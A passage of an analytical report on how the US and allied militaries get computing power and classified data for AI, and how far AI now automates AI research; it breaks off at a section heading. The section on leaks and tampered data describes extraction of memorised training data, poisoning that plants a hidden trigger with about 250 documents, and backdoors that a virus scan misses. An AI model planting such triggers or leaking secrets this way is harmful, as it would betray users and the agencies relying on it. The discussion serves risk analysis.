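Other orders in the memorandum add to the demand for computing power. Hegseth wants the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release, which is possible on secret networks only if enough approved chips are available to run them. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements not set by law, and Hegseth wants offices to be quicker to accept one another's authorisations to operate. These changes could remove months of paperwork, but they will not speed up construction.

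NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, required a compute roadmap within 90 days, by 3 September. Government Executive reported that the memorandum's protections against foreign adversaries cover data centres as well as models. If commercial owners respond by building to higher security standards, some of their sites may later be easier to accredit, though better protection against theft would not in itself authorise them to hold classified information.

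According to Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, the problem behind the directive is that the national security agencies depend on AI infrastructure they do not own. A roadmap can set the order in which agencies get computing power, but the machines must still be obtained.

### Commercial classified clouds

Computing power for secret work most often comes from a cloud company that builds separate data centres for it and rents them out by use. Amazon has done this since the CIA hired it in 2013 under a contract worth about $600 million. In December 2022 the Pentagon signed cloud contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, worth up to $9 billion in total, that also cover classified work. The five largest owners of AI chips are these four companies and Meta, which has no cloud business.

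This access is privileged because an ordinary customer cannot rent a chip in a secret data centre at any price. However, more customers are now permitted to do so. *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) reports that Amazon launched a Secret Cloud for private industry's classified work in June 2026. A contractor that designs secret equipment can now rent approved computing power instead of building its own.

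Amazon also offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits, which work like prepaid vouchers. Credits make computing cheaper for an agency but do not add chips to secret sites. They also encourage the agency to move its software and data onto Amazon's systems, and moving them off again costs money.

Amazon's building plans probably matter more than its discounts. In November 2025 it said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for the US government, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. By comparison, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for all its work at the end of that year. But Amazon's capacity figure includes sites for sensitive unclassified work as well as secret and top secret ones, so it is only an upper limit on the new classified capacity.

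In July 2026, CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to leading AI developers, arranged to put its cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centres for intelligence and defence agencies. The contractor Leidos will handle accreditation, secure design and cyber operations. Constantin notes that a commercial cloud provider cannot do these tasks. The arrangement gives agencies a supplier outside the five giants, but it makes CoreWeave dependent on Leidos to get the data centres approved.

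Cloud companies have a reason to hesitate before putting chips on a secret network, because they can then no longer rent those chips to the public. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that GPU rental prices had risen by about 30 percent that year. A supplier will probably want a long commitment before it gives up that income. Anthropic's rent for the Colossus sites, at up to $15 billion a year, is 75 times the ceiling of each AI contract the Pentagon signed in 2025, so an agency cannot assume that its budget makes it an important customer.

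### Government supercomputers and the Genesis Mission

An agency that owns a computer can use it without having to outbid other customers. The US government's largest machines belong to the energy department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons and do civilian science. The laboratories already have guards, staff with security clearances and accredited buildings, so they can probably turn new chips into secure computing power sooner than a company that has none of these.

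The weakness of this route is that public supercomputers are smaller than the largest company ones. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was the largest known public AI supercomputer in May 2025, yet it had less than a quarter of the performance of xAI's Colossus, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*. It is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, so AI projects have to compete for time on it. A public supercomputer can still run a frontier model that a company has trained elsewhere. In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at the three nuclear weapons laboratories.

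The Genesis Mission is an attempt to make greater use of these laboratories. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and told the energy department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in an "American Science and Security Platform". Under Hegseth's memorandum, the Pentagon plans to use this platform. It would get access through another department and compete with researchers working on fusion or new materials. How privileged that access is depends on who decides whose work runs first.

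The department also relies on companies for new machines. In October 2025 it joined Nvidia and Oracle in announcing Solstice, a planned system at Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At rated speeds, that is a little over 1 percent of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025. For two other machines, at Oak Ridge, the department agreed to host the computers while AMD and its partners supplied the equipment and capital, with both sides sharing the computing power. The government's computing time there depends on that agreement, not just on hosting the machines.

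### Data centres on army land

The army's offer to data centre developers has no such provision. In November 2026 it invited bids to build commercial data centres and power plants at nine sites. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the terms in *Армия США объявила о плане создания центров обработки данных для искусственного интеллекта*. Five sites are bases: Fort Bragg, Fort Hood, Fort Rucker, Fort McCoy and Joint Base Lewis-McChord. The other four, Blue Grass, Pine Bluff, Tooele and Sierra, are depots or arsenals.

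Private investors would pay for construction and operation, and the army does not promise to buy any electricity or computing power. The leases run for 25 years and can be extended, and bids are due by 18 January 2027. The army will only consider bids that include a power source, but a data centre is optional. The developer must be able to supply the base with backup electricity within an hour of a grid failure and keep it going for at least 14 days.

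The programme has moved beyond a single experiment. *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026) reports that an earlier call for ideas from industry drew 200 proposals. In March 2026, the army chose companies for talks about large data centres at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah.

On these terms, hosting a data centre gives the army privileged access to electricity, but not to the data centre's computing power. The electricity is valuable because it can keep a base's lights and radars on for two weeks. However, the tenant could rent every chip to an advertising company, and an army office that wanted some of them would have to sign a contract like any other customer. If anyone gets privileged access at the outset, it is the developer, who gets a large site that few competitors can use.

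The leases could still help the army get computing power. Because the buildings would stand on military property, it could be easier to secure part of them for secret work. As landlord, the army would also have some bargaining power. A 25-year lease will outlast several generations of chips, so the army could negotiate for capacity whenever the tenant wants to expand or replace equipment. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, recommends attaching basic safety and security conditions to government approvals for AI infrastructure, and a lease would be a natural place for them.

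The nine sites could give the army access to computing power later. It would have that access once a contract reserved a number of chips for it, gave it first refusal on spare capacity, or let it take over machines in an emergency. For secret work, it would also need an accredited hall. Opening the sites would not by itself give the army access, so it would be a mistake to count all nine as military computing power today.

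### Legal priority over other buyers

An agency can also use the law to have its orders filled before those of other customers. The Defense Production Act of 1950, whose main powers Congress must renew periodically, lets the president require companies to accept certain contracts for national defence and fill them first. The Commerce Department runs this system for most industrial goods and services. A "DO" rating gives a government order priority over unrated orders, and a "DX" rating gives it priority over DO orders as well.

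Suppose a chipmaker can deliver 10,000 chips in March and has promised them all to a cloud company. The army then places a DO-rated order for 2,000. If the chipmaker cannot meet both orders on time, it has to fill the army's first and deliver 2,000 of the cloud company's chips late. The Act protects the chipmaker from paying damages for delays caused by complying with it. The army still pays for its chips, but it gets them sooner than it would without the rating.

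Because the rules cover services, an agency could probably put a rating on an order for cloud computing too. But a company may reject a rated order for something it does not supply. A cloud provider with no classified data centre could therefore turn down an order for classified computing, and the rating would not help the agency create such a centre. A rating would probably be more useful on orders for the parts of a new secure site, such as chips, cooling equipment and transformers. Nvidia makes most of the world's AI chips, so a rating on an order to that one company could have a large effect.

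Using the power heavily could delay new AI models for the military as well as everyone else. The customers waiting behind a rated order could include OpenAI, Google and the other companies whose models the Pentagon wants, and these companies may release their next models later if they lose chips they had planned to train on.

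## Privileged access to data

Armed forces and intelligence agencies hold a lot of data that others could not collect or would break the law by collecting. For example, if a submarine passed a sensor in 2019, only whoever ran the sensor has the recordings. US law can put an army's order for chips ahead of other customers' orders, but recordings of past events can't be manufactured to order.

| Type of data | Typical contents | Why the web is a poor substitute |
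|---|---|---|
| Sensor recordings | Sonar, radar returns, infrared video | Few civilians own the sensors or get near the targets |
| Intercepts | Phone calls, messages, radio traffic | People do not publish their private conversations |
| Combat records | Drone video, orders, damage reports | Armies release short clips, mostly of successes |
| Logistics records | Spare parts, fuel, repairs, deliveries | They reveal which units are ready to fight |
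| Labelled target images | Pictures with each vehicle outlined and named | Public photographs mostly show vehicles close up and in good light |

A label is the right answer attached to an example, such as "tank" next to the outline of a tank. The people who label images must be able to recognise the object, and they also need security clearances if the images are secret.

A model trained on the web may produce correct figures for a tank's weight and range but fail to detect a tank under a camouflage net in infrared video. However, much secret material is ordinary prose, such as memos and meeting notes, which commercial models can already process well. The data missing from the web are mostly observations of things that only soldiers and spies see or hear.

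### Three ways for a model to use secret data

The least invasive method is retrieval, which lets a model read documents when somebody asks a question. Software cuts the agency's documents into passages, and a small model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software stores the lists in an index with a record of who may read each passage. When an analyst asks a question, the software turns it into numbers the same way, finds the closest passages that the analyst may read, and pastes their text into the model's input. The model then writes an answer based on those passages.

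Retrieving documents does not change a model's weights, so the model itself retains no secrets. They remain in the index, in any saved conversation and in the answer, so the whole system must run on a classified network. The main attraction is that analysts can retrieve only what their jobs allow, according to Brian Raymond, head of the supplier Unstructured, quoted in The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* Deleting a document from the index keeps it out of later answers. Nicolas Chaillan, founder of the AI platform Ask Sage, told Fortune (2026) that the market for using AI securely in government is probably worth $2 billion.

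Retrieval gives a model facts but does not teach it a new skill. A report about a submarine's propeller will not help a model recognise the propeller's sound. To teach it that skill, the agency can fine-tune a model that has already been trained. A team with security clearance collects examples with correct answers, say 20,000 recordings labelled with the name of each vessel. The team sets some aside for testing and trains the model on the rest.

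One form of fine-tuning reduces computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small correction to add to them. If one block of weights is a grid W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, the adjusted block is W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training then adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1 percent as many. Whatever the model learns during fine-tuning, including any secret it memorises, is stored in a separate file called an adapter, and removing the adapter restores the original model. If the team adjusts all the weights instead, the new knowledge spreads through the whole model, though the team can still go back to the copy it started from.

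The most thorough method is to include secret data in the training mix from early on, alongside public text or images, so that the model forms its basic patterns from both. At frontier scale this would take thousands of chips in buildings approved for secret work. Such buildings are scarce, so the method is more practical for smaller, specialised models. After training, the weights hold general patterns from the secret data and some passages word for word. There is no separate file to remove, and destroying the original document does not change the model. The only sure way to remove a secret is to retrain from a copy of the model saved before it was trained on that secret.

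If a model's fine-tuning or early training used secret data, an agency has to protect its weights as carefully as the data. A company therefore cannot simply put the improved model back into its public product. The military also has to repeat the training for each new model, which makes it harder to meet Hegseth's target of deploying the latest models within 30 days of release.

### The plan to train on classified data

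In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, large language models on classified networks could process secret documents but could not be trained on them, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Earlier training contracts had covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data.

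A copy of a company's model would be trained on the classified data in accredited data centres. The Department of War would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. The Pentagon planned to start with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, and measure how well the models performed. This order is sensible because the case for risking classified data is weaker if training barely improves a model's reading of satellite images.

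Owning the data does not settle who owns the trained model. The model would contain traces of the government's secrets, as well as weights that the company spent heavily on. The government and the company would have to agree on who may copy the model and what happens to it when the contract ends.

There seems to be no public report that the classified training has begun. Under secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved from Anthropic's models to others by early September, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Switching suppliers would be more expensive after classified training, because an adapter fits only the model it was trained with. The Pentagon would keep its examples and tests but have to train again on the new supplier's model.

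### The Pentagon's rules for sharing its own data

Before a company can train on military data, somebody in the military has to find the data and agree to release it. The "Data Decrees" are meant to make that easier. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, set out these five rules in a May 2021 memorandum, "Creating Data Advantage". Offices must treat data as belonging to the whole department, list it in a shared catalogue, let other software read it automatically, store it in formats that do not depend on one product, and protect it with good security practices.

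Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 ordered the Pentagon's central AI office to enforce these rules. The military services and other parts of the Department of War had 30 days to hand over their data catalogues, covering every level of classification, and the same was to apply to intelligence data. The AI office may direct the release of any departmental data to "cleared users with valid purpose", within security guidelines. That wording could also cover contractors' engineers with security clearances.

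An office that refuses a data request from the AI office has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can resolve the matter or take it to the deputy secretary. The rule sets no deadline for handing over the data. But it gives offices less reason to refuse, because they must now defend a refusal to a senior official, whereas before they could block a request by ignoring it.

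Offices have good reasons to refuse to share data. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, a young member of the Air National Guard whose technical job gave him wide access, turned out to have posted secret documents on the chat service Discord. Wider sharing helps developers, but it also gives any careless or disloyal person access to more data.

The War Data Platform, a rebuilt version of an older analytics system called Advana, brings the data together. According to the acquisition website AFACPO, a second memorandum of 9 January split Advana into this platform, a financial management tool and a set of application services. *Major changes to Pentagon's financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the government chose Accenture to connect the parts under a five-year order worth over $821 million.

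The platform's first big job is to help the Pentagon get a clean audit of its finances. The Pentagon has failed eight times and wants to pass by 2028. Its chief financial officer, Jules Hurst, said fixing all the underlying systems within two years was not feasible, so officials are copying data from them into the platform and reconciling it there. They found 70 critical systems that hold most of the financial data. MeriTalk (2026) reports a similar problem at the Defense Logistics Agency, which handles roughly 13 billion transactions and is trying to standardise practices that have made its data hard to share. The central AI office's data work covers 800 sources and reaches about three million users.

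NSPM-11 extends data sharing beyond the Pentagon. The White House gave the intelligence director, the secretaries of war and energy, and the head of the National Security Agency until 3 October 2026 to start joint exchanges of AI data and models, open to several "enclaves", or separately secured networks. Small Wars Journal (2026) expects these exchanges to need lasting funding and cooperation between agencies. A model fine-tuned on one agency's informant reports may also reveal parts of them to another agency's staff, so the receiving network needs the same protection as the original reports.

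### Ukraine opens its battlefield data

As far as is publicly known, Ukraine has gone further than the United States in letting outsiders train AI on military data. In January 2026 it launched the Dataroom, a secure environment where its defence companies could train and check their software with Palantir's help (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). By June more than 100 Ukrainian companies were using it, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

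Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said on 12 March that the country would open battlefield data to its allies. He described millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights (The Straits Times, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*). An agreement with Germany followed in April, according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026).

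Under a deal signed on 24 August, Britain became the first foreign partner to get access to Avengers Labs, the Ukrainian ministry's platform for training drone AI. In return, Britain offered help from its universities, researchers and technology companies. One of the first products is a sensor made from buried fibre-optic cable, which will guard a British defence site against "protestors and hostile actors", according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. Britain is also considering using the data to identify targets, according to a defence source cited in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026).

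Avengers Labs holds about 5 million labelled frames showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Most come from DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system. Slovo i Dilo's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026), summarising a New York Times report, gives the figure as 5 million videos, but the ministry counts frames. At 25 frames a second, 5 million frames would make only about 56 hours of video, though still frames from many flights are more useful for training than 56 hours of video from a few.

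A company can choose a category of footage, such as tanks in winter or trucks at night, and train its model on it inside a sealed system without watching it. It cannot download the data, which the ministry anonymises and releases after a delay to protect troops still fighting, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. The company takes away only the trained model, which it can install on a drone or ground robot. Its owners and managers must have no ties to Russia, among other conditions.

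About 30 Ukrainian companies were using Avengers Labs by November, and 12 British ones were to follow. The companies pay nothing for the data but must give Ukraine's armed forces licences for the software they make with it. The licence agreements have no separate provisions on human rights. Ukraine holds that the governments of the countries receiving access are responsible for compliance with the Geneva Conventions.

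### Unit 8200's language model

Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli army, used secret data to train its own language model. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a 6 March 2025 investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, found that the unit was training the model on millions of intercepted conversations between Palestinians. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed, and one put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and it is unclear whether the army has put it into use.

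The unit had first asked OpenAI for direct access to its model, and OpenAI refused. The models available then were also trained mostly on formal Arabic and could not interpret spoken dialects, according to Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader. Phone calls and private chats are rarely available online in the quantities needed for training.

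A call in which somebody tells a friend to come outside has no intelligence value, but it is a good example of how people talk. An agency that trains models therefore has a reason to keep calls it would otherwise delete. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that data from people suspected of no crime was being used to build a tool that could later help cast suspicion on people. The army declined to answer specific questions and said that professionals apply a rigorous process to its use of technology.

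Microsoft later restricted services to an Israeli military unit in response to a different report. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had stored large volumes of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief*, leaked company documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, not all of which necessarily belonged to Unit 8200. On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit within Israel's defence ministry. The public evidence does not establish whether the calls on Azure were among those used to train the language model.

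The Guardian reported that the data seemed to have left the Netherlands by then, soon after the investigation came out, and that Unit 8200 had planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft finished its review in 2026 and announced stricter checks before deals with security agencies. But The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) reported that Microsoft's lawyers had worked only from the company's business records and never looked at what the military had stored. Microsoft gave customer privacy as the reason. A cloud company can cut off storage, but it may not know what its customer kept there and cannot stop the customer from taking a copy elsewhere.

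### Does more secret data make better models?

The best public evidence that privileged access to data is valuable comes from Ukraine. The Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* reports that a detection system trained on the Avengers data processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. The ministry also claims that a private company could hardly build a comparable dataset. The number of companies that want access supports this claim, since they agree to give away software licences to get it.

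The 70 percent figure does not measure false alarms. According to Slovo i Dilo, one company using the platform reported a false-positive rate of under 5 percent during training, which could mean either the share of non-targets wrongly flagged or the share of alarms that are false. Suppose drones film 100,000 objects, of which 1,000 are targets, and the system finds 700 of the targets. If it wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 99,000 objects, it raises 4,950 false alarms. If 5 percent of its alarms are false, it raises only about 37.

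Neither number shows how much the secret data contributed. To find out, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with the secret data and once with only public and synthetic data, and test both versions on real combat footage excluded from both training sets. The Pentagon could run this comparison, perhaps with the benchmark datasets that its 2025 contracts allow it to share, but no government seems to have published one.

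In a rough parallel from finance, Bloomberg trained a language model in 2023 partly on its own large archive of financial documents. Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, by Xianzhi Li and colleagues, found that OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4 beat Bloomberg's model on most of the tasks where the two could be compared. This result should not carry over to sensor data, because sonar recordings are much rarer on the web than financial text. But for reading reports and drafting plans, a newer general model with retrieval may well beat an older one trained on secret data.

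Expertise or software is also often scarcer than data. Unit 8200 already had its intercepts when it began exploring language models in late 2022, but it made little progress until the war brought in reservists from technology companies who knew how to build such models. One Pentagon official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid Claude subscription at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features that GenAI.mil lacked, such as the ability to build agents, rather than to missing data.

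Combat data can also become less useful with age. Hegseth's memorandum describes two decades of combat data as an American advantage, and China, which last fought a major war in 1979, has no comparable data. But much of the American data comes from Iraq and Afghanistan, where American forces were looking for insurgents in pickup trucks and faced little threat from enemy aircraft. It may be of limited help in finding warships in the Pacific while an enemy is jamming the sensors. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, similarly argues that Ukraine's data may be less useful in wars fought with other weapons.

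Armies tend to have more data about themselves than about their enemies. South Korea's forces, for example, may have plenty of data on their own drones but little on enemy ones, according to Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) in *ROK Defense M&S in the Age of Hyperscale AI*. Closed networks make this worse by cutting off researchers from public datasets and tools, so the researchers rely on restricted or synthetic data that may not resemble real combat.

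Poor labels can cancel out the benefit of a large collection. If analysts mislabel 100 of 1,000 test images, a perfect model will score only 90 percent, and a model that has learned the analysts' mistakes can score higher. The problem is worse when the labels describe people, because there may be no fact to check them against. +972 Magazine's sources said that vague suspicion is often enough to hold a Palestinian in the West Bank without trial. A model trained with past detainees as examples of dangerous people would learn whom the army suspected, and its predictions could then seem to confirm those suspicions.

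The claim that privileged data gives an advantage is strongest for images, sounds and dialects that are missing from public data, provided the examples are recent and well labelled. There is little evidence that more secret documents improve a general model's reasoning.

### Leaks and tampered data

Language models can repeat passages from their training data word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of verbatim passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by generating large amounts of text and picking out what it had probably memorised. Some passages contained names and phone numbers, and some appeared in only one document in the training data. A military model could likewise reproduce an informant's name from its training data.

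A classified network does not solve this, because its users do not all have the same access. Agencies divide their most sensitive secrets into compartments. Ten compartments allow 1,023 combinations of access, and no agency could maintain a separate model for each. Instructing a model not to reveal a secret is weak protection, since users often find ways around instructions. It is safer to fine-tune the model for skills, such as understanding a dialect, and to keep names and places in documents that retrieval software can withhold from users without permission. Emily Harding, also at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls the underlying problem a Catch-22, because AI is less effective with too little data, but too much creates a security risk.

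Attackers can also tamper with a model by getting false or malicious examples into its training data. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a hidden trigger in models of several sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters. About 250 malicious documents were enough for every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and frontier models are far larger. But the finding undermines the idea that a big enough dataset dilutes a small amount of poison.

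Outsiders cannot edit military data, but an enemy can still corrupt it because the enemy's actions help to create much of it. Russian troops can put out decoy tanks, and if Ukrainian labellers mistake them for real ones, a model trained on those labels learns to identify decoys as tanks. People who know that an army records their phone network can plant false conversations on it. Developers can reduce the risk by recording where each example came from and checking labels against later evidence, such as photographs of the destroyed target.

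Someone can also tamper with a model before it enters a closed network. According to Lee and colleagues, South Korean researchers who want to bring a public model's weights into such a network must first prove that the file carries no risk of viruses or hacking. A virus scan would miss a hidden trigger, because the trigger consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model rather than a separate piece of malicious code. It may do nothing until somebody types the right phrase.

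## Automating the development of military AI

In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War predicts that "AI-enabled warfare" and "AI-enabled capability development" will redefine military affairs within a decade. AI-enabled warfare is the use of AI in operations, such as when a drone picks out a tank by itself. AI-enabled capability development is the use of AI to make military systems, such as when an agent writes the drone's software. An armed force can automate either without the other. Engineers built sea mines that explode without a human command long before AI existed, and an army could have AI write nearly all the code for a weapon that fires only when a soldier pulls the trigger.

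### Levels of automation

Epoch AI has a scale for how much of a task AI does. At AL0, AI does none of the task. At AL3, it does large pieces under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of the task from a short instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it does the whole task with no human involved.

Anthropic has applied this scale to its own AI research and development. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude operated at AL4 in 26 percent of that work by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It operated at AL3 or above in more than 90 percent and had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. These are the company's own ratings, and according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, it acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. No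 defence body seems to have published a comparable figure, so any comparison with military AI development has to rely on individual projects.

### From coding to choosing what to research

Coding is probably the most automated task. Anthropic published a paper on the subject in June 2026, and press accounts differ on how much of the company's code Claude writes. The Next Web published *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder published *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The Pentagon does not seem to publish how much of its code AI writes. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Pentagon staff had made more than 100,000 custom agents on GenAI.mil by July 2026. Many of these probably do small office jobs.

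AI companies have handed part of their data labelling to AI as well. Training a chatbot takes many judgements about which of two answers is better. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a model instead of human raters to pick the less harmful answer, based on a list of written principles. This works because the model can already interpret ordinary language. It helps less with a new enemy radar, because no existing model can identify it and a person with a security clearance has to label it first. In 2024 the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, announced a labelling programme worth about $700 million.

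Simulation lets an AI system practise the same task thousands of times. Companies train agents on imitation websites and office software, and DARPA has trained AI pilots in simulated air combat. In 2023 one of them flew a modified F-16 against an F-16 with a human pilot. Much work still had to be done during flight testing, and DARPA's team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight software over 21 test flights.

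An AI agent can run experiments by editing code, starting a training run, reading the result and deciding what to try next. One benchmark tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's findings from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Defence laboratories have published little about whether they let agents run experiments this way.

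Testing is partly automated in both commercial and military AI development. Anthropic uses an automated monitor to check what its AI research agents do. The US Army has tried a tool that checks software against security rules, but people still run the military's field trials.

Companies can retrain models often. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In the military, data problems often stall retraining. Courtney (2026) explains in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that an Army team taking over a Navy model needs Army data to retrain it. If the Army labels and stores its data differently, engineers have to convert all of it first.

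People still choose most of the research questions. At the Pentagon, Hegseth set the seven Pace-Setting Projects, and each service and command had to name at least three projects of its own to follow them.

### How much faster AI research has become

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considers that estimate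 very uncertain.

Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures, estimating in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight because people had not put much effort into them and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. Anthropic also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Thomas Kwa of METR calculates from this figure that coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive, though he adds that others at METR disagree. Faster coding speeds up overall progress by a smaller factor because another step becomes the slowest. At Anthropic, that step is now human review of the code, The Next Web reports.

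METR's estimate also has limits. The benchmarks cover tasks with easily checked answers, which could make progress look faster than it is, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The first limit matters more for armed forces, because a computer can check in seconds whether a program runs, but nobody can tell whether a model can find camouflaged tanks in a new region without footage from there.

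AI is also weaker at judging research than at carrying it out, though it is improving. Anthropic compared a model's choice of the next step in a research session with the choice a human had made. The best model's choice was better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to the news site gentic.news. Choosing the next step is a much smaller decision than choosing a year's research programme. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

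A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible provides similar evidence. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* lists several advances in the contest that came from human theoretical insight, including Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights that cut training time by 21 percent. But Muon dates from October 2024, when agents were much weaker, so it is poor evidence of what they could find now. Another human advance on the list, a new way for the model to relate words to one another, is better evidence because it dates from January 2026.

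### Can the acceleration feed itself?

Economists have a simple model for this question. Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of compute, and let R be research effort. The model is:

growth of A per year = c × A^φ × R^λ

The constant c only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add to progress. Doubling the effort doubles progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work.

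The exponent φ (phi) measures how past progress affects further progress. Better software can provide better tools, which raises φ, but the easiest ideas get used up, which lowers it. When φ is below 1, each further percentage gain in quality takes more effort than the last. Computer chips are a well-known example. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

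Suppose AI does all the research and compute is fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The yearly increase in A is then proportional to A^(φ+λ). Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). This rate rises over time if φ + λ is above 1, or equivalently if λ/(1−φ) is above 1.

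With λ at 0.6 and φ at 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and research speeds itself up, so the growth rate of software quality doubles by the time quality has risen a thousandfold. If φ is 0.2 instead, the ratio is 0.75 and research does not speed itself up. Software still improves, but its growth rate falls to a quarter of its initial value over the same thousandfold rise.

Nobody knows which case applies, because researchers cannot observe A or R directly and must estimate them from the history of particular kinds of software. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024) found a ratio below 1 for a leading chess program and above 1 for computer vision. Even a good estimate from the past might not hold later, since φ could fall as the easy improvements run out.

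The assumption that R rises with A is also doubtful, because research takes experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use chips. If twice as many AI researchers share the same chips, they may spend most of their time waiting to use them. In the extreme case R does not rise at all, and growth slows whenever φ is below 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how well researchers can replace computing power. One version of their calculation suggested that researchers can replace it easily. Another, which allowed for experiments growing along with the largest models, suggested that they can hardly replace it at all.

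METR saw no sign that a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. Infobae reports that METR changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and is not confident in this conclusion. A doubling of speed within a year is some evidence for a feedback loop, but the growth rate could instead rise once, as AI takes over more of the work, and then level off.

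A military that ran such a loop on its own secret network would face a shortage of computing power much sooner than Anthropic would, because few of the military's chips are approved for classified work. For now, militaries benefit mainly from the loop at the companies.

### Buying models that AI helped to build

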